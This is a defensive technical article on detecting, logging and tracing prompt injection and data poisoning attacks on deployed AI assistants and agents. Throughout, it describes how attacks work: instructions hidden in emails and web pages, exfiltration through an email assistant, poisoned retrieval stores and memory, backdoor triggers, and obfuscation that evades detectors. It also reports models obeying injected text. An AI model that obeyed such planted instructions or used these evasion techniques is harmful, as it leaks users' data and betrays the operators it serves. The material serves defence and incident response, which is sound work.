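# Blocking prompt injection and data poisoning attacks on deployed AI systems during an incident

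## How malicious input reaches a deployed AI system

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on an AI system through the text and data it takes in. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the system will read, such as an email, and the system follows them even though they came from someone with no authority over it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants entries in data the system learns from or searches, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Neither attack requires a stolen password or a break-in. Assistants that answer questions from a company's documents routinely read text written by other people, and so do agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a code interpreter.

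An attack of this kind on a live system is a security incident for the organisation that runs it (the operator). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the general guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a definition from US law that covers any event that actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority. The operator then has to recognise the malicious input, find where it came from, cut it off, clean up what it left behind and change the system so that the attack stops working. How hard each task is depends a good deal on how the input got in.

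### What enters the model

These systems run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In a finished product, the model usually receives the user's question as part of a longer text assembled by software. The text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might tell the model that it is a bank's assistant and must keep to banking. The user's message follows. Many systems also insert passages that look relevant from a retrieval store, an indexed collection of documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent adds whatever its tools return, such as the text of a web page, and some agents add memory, which consists of notes they saved in earlier sessions.

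Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives its prompts, retrieves documents if it has a store, reasons about the next step, writes and runs a tool call, adds the result to its context and repeats. A single request can therefore bring in a lot of outside text that the user never looks at. Wang and colleagues sort the inputs by how far an operator can trust them. The system prompt and the user's message count as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. Retrieved documents and training data fall in between, because most research treats them as safe but some attackers can reach them. The model receives all its inputs in a single context, with textual markers between the parts, whereas a conventional program would have a separate interface for each kind of input.

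Training data shapes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, before the model receives a prompt, and it leaves no visible text in that prompt. The model provider, the company that trains the model and serves it to operators, gathers most of this data from the open web, and there is too much for anyone to read through. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text.

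### Injection, jailbreaking and poisoning

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the operator's. For example, a customer might tell an airline's chatbot that its refund rules have been lifted, then ask for a refund.

People often use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection, and the two do overlap. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with something harmful. A jailbreak targets safety limits, many of them set by the model provider, while an injection tries to override the authority of whoever is entitled to instruct the system. A user who gets a chatbot to explain lock-picking by casting it as a burglar in a play has jailbroken it, even if there was no operator instruction to override. An attacker can also use a jailbreak as part of an injection.

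In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not need access to the system. They place instructions in content that the system will read on someone else's behalf. In one of NIST's examples, an email assistant reads a hostile message and forwards the user's other mail to the attacker, which is a form of exfiltration (sending out private data). The victim is often the user, who has done nothing unusual, so banning the account that triggered the attack would punish the wrong person.

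Data poisoning can happen in three places, including the retrieval store and agent memory. Somebody with editing rights to a staff wiki, for example, can change the page on expense limits, and an assistant that retrieves the page will quote the new limit to everyone who asks. One document may be enough for an attacker, since NIST cites research in which a single crafted document in a store served several different hostile aims. In the case of agent memory, an assistant might read a travel blog for its user, save a note that a certain agency is the user's favourite, and book through that agency two months later, when the blog post may no longer exist. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this carrying of compromised information from one session to the next among the main ways agents fail.

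The third place is the training set. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of fake reviews slipped into a dataset so that the model favours particular products. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace the content. Poisoned training data can also install a backdoor, so that the model looks normal until a certain trigger, such as a secret phrase, makes it behave differently.

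Sources label these attacks differently. CoSAI reserves "data poisoning" for training data. NIST classifies a poisoned retrieval store under indirect prompt injection, while Wang and colleagues classify it under the supply chain. The categories overlap because a planted document may contain an instruction, a false statement or both. The difference matters to an operator because a detector that looks for instructions will miss a wiki page that merely gives the wrong expense limit.

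### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Model providers try to keep the parts of the context separate. They tag each stretch of text with its role (system, user, the model's own reasoning, tool output) and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. The model is supposed to treat text tagged as tool output as information for its answer, never as instructions.

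Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role tags determine how a model represents the text inside them. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. In that last case it scored only 2% as user text, so the style of the text affected the model's representation of its role more than the tag did.

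Attacks also succeeded more often when the probes measured more confusion about roles. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest.

However, when Ye and colleagues hid plain injections in a web page in the same paper, most of the models they tested ignored nearly all of them, with attack success rates of 0 to 2% (one small model followed them 26% of the time). The models may have resisted because they identified the text as tool output, in which case they should resist unfamiliar attacks too, or because the requests resembled attacks in their training, in which case new wording may get through. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation. They cite other researchers' findings that human attackers and adaptive methods reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark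 scores. I think these findings are strong circumstantial evidence for it.

 

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that security engineers already know. In an SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor writes the input so that the database runs part of it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, that the resemblance is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way.

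Parameterised queries are a complete fix for SQL injection. The developer writes the command in advance with gaps in it, and passes the visitor's input separately to fill them. The database engine never interprets that input as a command, whatever it contains. This works because databases already handle commands and data differently.

A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In David C's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model processes both the request and the CV as text from which to predict the next token. Developers can train the model to prioritise its instructions, mark the data sections or scan for attacks, but these measures add a distinction that the model itself lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix like the parameterised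 queries used against SQL injection.

The post instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and therefore advises limiting what a confused model can do. Ordinary software outside the model should constrain its actions, and a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not suit a language model.

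The argument concerns the model, so firm guarantees are still possible elsewhere in the system. For example, a model with no means of sending email cannot forward anyone's mail, whatever instructions it receives. The argument is also limited to current models and claims a strong likelihood, not a certainty. Either way, an operator in the middle of an incident cannot expect a patch that makes the model immune, so the response has to work without one.

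### Where containment sits in an incident

Incident responders commonly divide their work into six steps: prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, recover and learn. NIST's guide, SP 800-61, long used a similar four-phase cycle. Nelson and colleagues dropped that cycle in Revision 3, which replaced the 2012 version in April 2025. They explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and teams usually resolved them within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They instead arrange the work under six broader "Functions", and they want lessons shared as soon as anyone learns them.

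Containment and eradication are both part of the Respond Function. Containment means "preventing the expansion of an incident". Eradication removes what keeps the attack going, such as malware, a breached account or an exploitable flaw. The guide also suggests deciding how long a containment measure will last, from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent solution. This is useful for AI systems, where a hastily added filter can easily stay in place after the reason for it has gone.

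The guide covers computer systems in general, and CoSAI's framework adapts it to AI. CoSAI is a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open with more than 40 industry partners, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The framework's cover is dated 27 October 2025, though a line inside misprints the year as 2026. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the framework's release on 18 November 2025.

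| Step | NIST Function | Examples for an AI system, from CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | List datasets, models and prompts; decide who may put new model weights into production |
| Detect | Detect | Monitor prompts, outputs and tool calls |
| Contain | Respond | Switch to a safe snapshot, throttle access, revoke leaked keys |
| Eradicate | Respond | Remove poisoned data and other root causes |
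| Recover | Recover | Rebuild or retrain from a trusted baseline and test before full service |
| Learn | Identify (Improvement) | Update threat models, monitoring and later training |

The CoSAI framework maps its advice to the new Functions, but its workflow chapters still follow the four phases from 2012. This matters little, since Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever cycle suits them. The framework's distinction between five system designs, from a bare model to an agent with a retrieval store, is more useful because the sources that feed the model determine what a responder can disconnect. The framework also includes playbooks for particular attacks. It consists of checklists and case studies, and offers more guidance on what to try than on how well each measure performs.

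### How these incidents differ from ordinary ones

The harmful input is plain language. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) points out that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the exchange looks like any other successful request at the network level. There may be no malware or stolen credential for the usual tools to detect. Signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known attacks, are also less effective here than against malware because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in almost unlimited ways.

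A malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, because a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the system typically draws from them with some randomness. Investigators therefore cannot count on re-running an attack to see what it did. They have to reconstruct it from logs, which is why CoSAI wants operators to keep the raw outputs as well as the prompts. Randomness also makes repairs harder to test, and Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that a single passed test verifies nothing. If an attack still works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten tests in a row will all come out clean about 35% of the time. It takes 29 tests to bring the chance that every one comes out clean below 5%.

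There may be no faulty line of code to correct. In ordinary incident response, as Microsoft describes it in a post on its security blog, responders trace a known path through the code, find the defect and patch it. With a model, the cause lies in a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and user input. Sometimes the software around the model also has an ordinary flaw. NIST mentions attacks that leak data through the way a chat window displays images. Developers can change the display to block that route, but the model will still follow the next hidden instruction that closely enough resembles one from its user.

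## Recognising malicious input from known attack patterns

An operator who cannot make a model immune to injection can still try to recognise hostile text before the model reads it. The usual tool is a detector, a separate program that checks each incoming email, web page or tool result. If the detector marks the text as an attack, the system drops it or asks a person what to do. Detectors are popular because an operator can add one without changing the model or the agent.

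Every detector misses some attacks and flags some harmless content, which is called a false positive. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, so a catch rate means little without the false positive rate. Operators can use signatures, trained classifiers, or a language model that judges what the text is meant to do, listed here from least to most expensive.

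### Signatures

A signature filter compares incoming text with a list of fixed patterns and reports whether it finds a match. Shire and Kim (2026) built a simple one as a baseline for testing detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. Its keywords and regular expressions (patterns that allow some variation in wording) cover phrases that tell a model to drop its instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoded text. The filter classifies the text as an injection if any pattern matches.

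Signature matching is fast enough to use on almost anything. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion URLs and roughly 200 tebibytes of content. They ruled out machine-learning detectors because these would need too much computation at that scale. Instead, they searched for 3,963 phrases, which they built by taking phrases from earlier research and creating variants with other verbs and nouns. The search algorithm finds all the phrases in one pass, in time proportional to the text's length, so searching for a long list takes hardly more time than searching for a short one.

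About half of the matches were wrong. The search produced 31,206 candidates, including some from two search engines for internet-connected servers, and manual checking left 15,387 real injections. Phrases on the list also appear in tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection, and a pattern cannot distinguish an attack from an article that quotes one. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its March 2026 article on web injections with a note telling AI agents not to obey the examples below. The note is harmless, but it is an instruction addressed to an AI, which many signatures are written to detect.

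A filter that matches known attack patterns misses new wording, languages it doesn't cover, and disguised text. Unit 42 describes pages where attackers inserted invisible characters, used lookalike letters from other alphabets, or split a sentence across several page elements so that no single element contained the phrase. On other pages, a script assembles the text only after the page has loaded, so a scan of the original source doesn't find it. Operators can undo some of these tricks by decoding and normalising the text, and by scanning the page as the agent will receive it. But each disguise needs its own step, which someone has to think of first.

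### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system blocks the text. It can catch an attack whose exact wording nobody has listed. Most available classifiers are small by the standards of language models. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated fifteen in October, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so a long document may have to be split. The score applies to the whole piece, so finding the hostile sentence inside it takes a separate step.

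Liu tested these classifiers on the kind of text that agents actually process, which is mostly records, lists and short confirmations. Two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate workplaces and include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu replayed those calls without a language model to ensure that every result was harmless, then planted published attacks in the same data and replayed the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, provided emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

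The first two columns of figures in the table use each detector's default threshold. For the other three, Liu set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text in that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
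| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A task usually involves several tool calls, and one false positive is enough to stop it. ProtectAI v2 therefore blocked more than two thirds of the tasks even though it flagged less than a third of the outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change.

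PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu tested it only on attacks from the half of BIPIA that its developers had left out, but its training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, so the emails and code around those attacks resembled text it had trained on. Training on an attack did not help PIGuard when the attack appeared in a different context. It had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and it caught 52.1% of the outputs with those attacks, compared with 55.8% of the outputs with attacks it had never seen. The training sources that Liu could check for the Horizon-Labs detector contained no attack text from the benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, which is the form that attacks on agents take.

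An operator therefore cannot choose a detector by its published catch rate. False positive rates did carry over from one agent benchmark to the other, and they are easy to measure: an operator can run a detector over a sample of its own harmless traffic and count the alarms. Formatting also affects false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% at its default threshold, and it caught about as many attacks as before.

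The same products perform differently on other data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran several of them at fixed settings on 18 datasets. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the indirect injections and flagged only 0.4% of the harmless text. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of the indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of the harmless text. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless text.

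Fomin also trained new classifiers to find out why such tools look better in their developers' tests. Fomin measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. One classifier reached 0.996 in the standard test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets. When Fomin held back a whole dataset at a time and tested on that, the figure fell to 0.912. This may be partly because datasets are easy to tell apart. If every email in the training data is harmless, a classifier can score well by learning what emails look like.

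Classifiers that detect malicious input have particular trouble with harmless writing about security. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless security-related prompts from public sources and found that a classifier with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of them. (F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false positives.) No threshold solved the problem for any of the three classifiers they trained. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated the errors on examples the researchers had written themselves, but many errors remained on the public prompts. This was a stress test, and everyday false positive rates should be much lower. During an incident, however, staff may well ask the company's assistant about the attack, and their questions will resemble those 872 prompts.

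Classifiers also miss some types of attack more often than others. In Liu's breakdown of the BIPIA results, the hardest injections to detect were those that requested an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the suspicious text and a question about it. Liu gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The output was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Knowing the request should help, since a line about forwarding a file is normal between colleagues but odd if the user only wanted a summary of the inbox.

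With the threshold again set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks. They beat most of the classifiers, but the best classifiers caught more attacks with a fraction of the compute, since a judge runs a model of seven or eight billion parameters on every tool result. Both judge models are small and date from 2024. A current frontier model would probably judge better but cost more per document.

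The wording of a judge model's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Fomin tested four versions on Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,054 prompts. One version caught 11% of the indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts. Another, which told the model to act as a security analyst, caught 93% of the injections but flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. An operator who rewrites the judge's instructions during an incident is in effect installing a new detector and needs to measure its error rates again.

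Judges miss attacks that their question doesn't cover. Liu asked the Qwen judge about actions, and it caught 61% to 69% of attacks hidden in code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own request, for example by making it reply in code. Liu did not try other wordings, so could not establish how much of the gap came from the question. A judge is also a language model reading hostile text, so it has the weakness described earlier. Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise web pages and saw six cases in which a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. A judge needs no tools, so an attacker who fools it gets only a wrong verdict and still has to fool the agent behind it.

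### Evidence that attacks repeat

Signatures are useful only if attackers reuse their wording, and on the web they do. Khodayari and colleagues grouped 15,387 injections from 11,722 pages into 363 templates, where the injections in each template share most of their words. The 54 most common templates covered 95% of the injections. The most common, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another 144 templates appeared only once.

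The repetition in the study looks stronger than it is, for two reasons. The researchers could find only injections that contained a phrase on their list, so unusual wording was less likely to be counted. Some of the repetition also comes from individual sites printing the same line on every page, and five of the ten most common templates occurred on only one or two hosts. The other five spread further, and one appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always on a single page of each, which does suggest copying.

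Many of these injections stay up for a long time. The researchers checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the same Common Crawl pages. Among pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already carried an injection, and the share was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at twelve. These figures leave out injections that site owners had removed before October 2025. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary HTML elements were gone. Even so, a signature written for one of these pages would probably stay useful for months.

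About 70% of the injections were in parts of the server's response that a browser never displays, such as HTTP headers (technical fields sent with a page), comments and metadata. Page authors had concealed many of the rest, for instance with white text on a white background. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating concealment itself as a warning sign. This would miss injections in plain visible text, which was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's own web monitoring, at 37.8%.

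Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, at 8.0%, perhaps because plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden. The rates for full HTML and raw server responses were lower, partly because those inputs were too long for some models and the runs failed. The test measured only the summaries, and models with tools might act on the injections more or less often.

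### How many of these injections are malicious

Most people who put injections on web pages have motives other than theft. Khodayari and colleagues traced 78.4% of the injections to the sites' own operators. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to disrupt the AI systems reading the page, mostly by asking for nonsense. Over 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. An injection could belong to more than one group.

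Google found a similar pattern in its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its threat intelligence teams first searched for well-known phrases, but most matches were harmless, often from research papers, teaching material and security articles. They then had Gemini, Google's language model, classify the intent of each suspicious passage and judge whether it looked out of place in the document, and people reviewed the results. The remaining passages were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the files on a user's machine, but they were crude, and several looked like experiments.

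Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Unit 42 found more serious intent. It identified 22 techniques for building and hiding injections on live websites, and its examples include pages that try to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement containing hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing it. One page contained 24 injection attempts, apparently in the hope that a filter would miss at least one. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. Requests for irrelevant output were still the largest category, at 28.6%, but attempts to destroy data came second, at 14.2%.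 A security company's monitoring probably finds more criminal sites than a general crawl, which may explain much of the difference.

Later reports describe growing criminal interest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites hiding text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for these attacks in August. By October, the email security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both the reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). These reports don't show how common such attacks are, but the share of injections that are harmless, a majority in the earlier scans, may be falling.

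### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary text, which limits even a good detector. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl URLs, or about 1 in 124,000. Suppose 1 page in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious pages but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A second, more careful stage then examines only the flagged pages, keeping 95% of the real attacks and clearing 99% of the false positives.

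| Per million pages | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the agent would read | 10 | 999,990 |
| Pages the detector flags | 9 | about 5,000 |
| Pages still flagged after the second stage | about 9 | about 50 |

After the first stage, roughly one alarm in 560 is real. Nobody will read 5,000 alarms to find nine attacks, and a system that blocks automatically will turn away more than 500 harmless pages for each malicious one. After the second stage, about one alarm in seven is real, and a person can check the 59 flagged pages in an afternoon. Using two stages also keeps the amount of computation manageable, because the more demanding second stage reads about 5,000 pages instead of a million. Google's scan also used pattern matching first, then a model, then people.

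The assumed error rates are rather optimistic. At the rates Fomin measured for Prompt Guard 2, a million pages would produce about four real alarms and 4,000 false ones. Liu's judges wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless outputs on τ-bench at their default setting. A second stage with that error rate would leave 250 false alarms, and probably more, because the harmless pages that reach it are the ones that most resemble attacks.

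The rate from the web is only a stand-in for the rate in an operator's own traffic. It includes pages whose owners only want to keep scrapers away, so the rate of malicious pages that the study could detect must be lower. Attacks could be far more common in a support inbox that any stranger can write to, while an internal wiki may contain almost none.

The share of messages that are malicious also changes during an incident. If an attacker starts emailing a company and 1 message in 1,000 is now malicious, the same first-stage detector produces 900 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones per million messages, so roughly one alarm in seven is real even without a second stage. A threshold that gave too many false alarms before the attack can make sense while it lasts. A signature for the exact text of the current attack should do better still, and the operator can add it as soon as someone has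 a copy.

False positives accumulate when an agent reads many inputs during one task. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, an agent that reads 20 tool results has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, so automatic blocking would stop about one in ten harmless tasks of that length.

### Attackers who adapt

All the catch rates above come from attacks written without the particular detector in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a known defence succeed more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences tested. Operators should therefore treat a detector's catch rate as an upper limit, as Liu does for the October tests. The false positive rates are unaffected, since they depend only on harmless text.

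Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, which make up most of those observed on the web. A few dozen templates account for nearly all the injections in the largest study. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods in published research, and 85.2% of the methods Unit 42 counted for getting past a model's safeguards were plain persuasion, such as false claims of authority. Stopping copied attacks with little effort also leaves investigators more time for the others.

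The strength of this reply depends on which attacks the studies could detect. Khodayari's team and Google both began with lists of known phrases, and Unit 42 could count only what its own systems detected. A carefully disguised injection, written for one company's assistant and sent to it by email, would appear in none of these figures. The assistant's operator might get no alarm either, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that nobody is attacking.

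## Logging an attack and tracing it to its source

If a detector misses an injection, the operator may first learn of it from the result, such as an outgoing email that nobody remembers writing. Investigators then have to work out what the system read, what the model did next and who else received the same text. They can use only the records the system made at the time, so the investigation depends on what the operator chose to log before the attack.

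### What the log has to contain

CoSAI's framework lists twelve attributes for an AI system to record. Eight of them matter most for tracing an attack.

| Record | CoSAI field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | timestamp | In what order did events happen across different services? |
| User or machine account | identity | Who started the interaction? |
| Input to the model | prompt_text | What did the model read? |
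| Output of the model | completion_text | What did it produce, and did that include private data? |
| Retrieved documents | retrieved_docs | Which documents could have carried the attack? |
| Tool calls | tool_calls | What did the agent do, and with what arguments? |
| Model name and version | model_name/version | Which model did this, and had anyone swapped it? |
| Trace and session identifiers | trace_id/session_id | Which of these records belong together? |

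The other four (token counts, response times, confidence scores and measures of drift) are more useful for noticing that something is wrong. The framework separately calls for operators to keep each version of the system prompt. Without the version in use during the attack, an investigator can't tell whether the model broke a rule or was never given it.

CoSAI's list has a prompt field but no separate field for the text that a tool returns. If an operator records only the user's words in the prompt field, the logged tool calls will show that the assistant opened an email but not what the email contained. The log needs the full text sent to the model at each turn, or identifiers for retained copies of it.

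Raw outputs matter because a rerun may not reproduce the attack, and the provider may have updated the model by then. Even if the rerun does reproduce it, that shows only that the hostile text can have this effect, not that it did during the incident. Raw outputs can also contain things the user never saw, such as the address of an image that the chat window fetched.

None of these records can be created after an attack. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* recommends writing the incident response procedures before an AI system goes live, including how to pull the full history of prompts and responses.

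### Tracing a message back to its source and forward to other users

Suppose a property management firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and send email. The firm's mail server logs a message from a clerk's account to an unfamiliar address, with a list of tenants' bank details attached. The clerk had only asked the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

The investigator searches the tool calls and finds one that sent an email to that address at that time, so the message came from the assistant and not from someone using the clerk's password. The investigator uses the call's session identifier to find the model's output at that turn and the full prompt behind it, which contains the system prompt, the clerk's request and eleven emails. One of those emails contains the unfamiliar address in white text under the signature, beside an instruction to send the list. The email seems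 to come from a roofing contractor. The assistant's logs don't show whether the contractor wrote it or someone forged the contractor's address or took over the account, so the investigator checks the mail server's records and phones the contractor.

The investigator next looks for everyone else who received the email, searching the mail server by sender and wording as well as by message identifier because an attacker can send separate copies. The search shows that 40 employees received it. The assistant read it in 14 employees' sessions. In three of those sessions, the assistant tried to send a message to the attacker's address, and the mail server delivered two of the messages. The investigator also checks all 14 sessions for notes that the assistant saved to memory, since a saved instruction could take effect weeks later. An investigator can trace a poisoned document in a retrieval store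 the same way if the system records which documents it used for each answer.

Microsoft published a playbook with a comparable worked example in March 2026. A finance analyst follows a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarize it. The attacker has put an instruction after the # sign in the link. The tool copies the whole link into its prompt, and the instruction skews the summary. The playbook has five steps: find out which AI tools staff use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and keep watching. For the investigation, the security team uses Sentinel, Microsoft's log analysis product, to connect the tool's activity with outside links and the files it opened.

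A browser doesn't send the part of a link after the # to the website, so the site's logs wouldn't contain this instruction. The investigator would have to find it in the original link or in the prompt that the tool assembled. The company in Microsoft's example had not approved the tool, so it may have no log of that prompt. The example is also invented, and no data leaves the company, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

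A second playbook, which Microsoft published in June 2026, covers its Azure AI services and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Investigators first establish who used the system, when and through which service, then look at what the system opened before turning to alerts. This order suits a case that begins with a suspicious account or an alert, before anyone knows whether harm was done.

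### Triage

The 40 employees in the invented case need different responses, depending on how far the attack got.

| How far the attack got | Employees | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text never reached the model | 26 | No record of the assistant reading it | Save a copy, then keep the email away from the assistant |
| The model read it but did not act on it | 11 | A read, with no suspicious output or tool call | Also check for saved notes |
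| The model followed it, but the mail server refused the message | 1 | A tool call to the attacker's address and an error | Contain the assistant as for a successful attack |
| Data left the firm | 2 | A delivery record on the mail server | List the data and people affected, and call in legal counsel |

An attempt that a filter blocked before the model read it belongs with the 26. An email the model read but ignored is more worrying, because the model may obey it next time. When the mail server refuses a message, it prevents the loss, but the model has still followed a stranger's instruction and could do so again through a tool without that check.

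Microsoft's audit records for Copilot flag each file or email in which the system detected an injection, and each prompt in which it detected a jailbreak attempt. An investigator still needs the outputs and tool calls to establish whether the model followed the attacker's instructions. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that the June playbook treats the jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation. The playbook also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but heavy users and automated workflows can reach that number too.

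To confirm a data loss, the investigator usually needs a record from outside the assistant, such as the mail server's delivery log. Without one, it is safer to assume the data left. The June playbook takes this approach to passwords and keys. The operator has to deal with any that appeared in a model's response, even if there is no sign that anyone used them.

### Finding the injected passage

In the invented case, the attacker's address made the malicious passage easy to identify. An instruction to praise a product or leave out a fact has no such marker, so it is harder to find among the fifty pages the model may have read before producing the odd answer.

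*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for injected text in a document already known to contain some. The tool divides the document into sentences and cuts each sentence wherever two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning, which it measures by comparing the numbers a language model uses to represent them. It then looks for the shortest opening stretch of the document that a detector classifies as an attack. The detector did not flag that stretch without its last piece, so the last piece probably contains part of an injected instruction. The tool marks the piece, removes it and repeats the search until the detector classifies the rest as clean.

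An injection often includes material for its instruction to work on, such as a sentence the model is supposed to repeat. A detector that looks for instructions will miss this material, so PromptLocate examines the pieces of text that follow each marked instruction. A small language model calculates how probable the text after those pieces is, with and without them. If including the pieces makes that text less probable, they probably don't belong to the original document.

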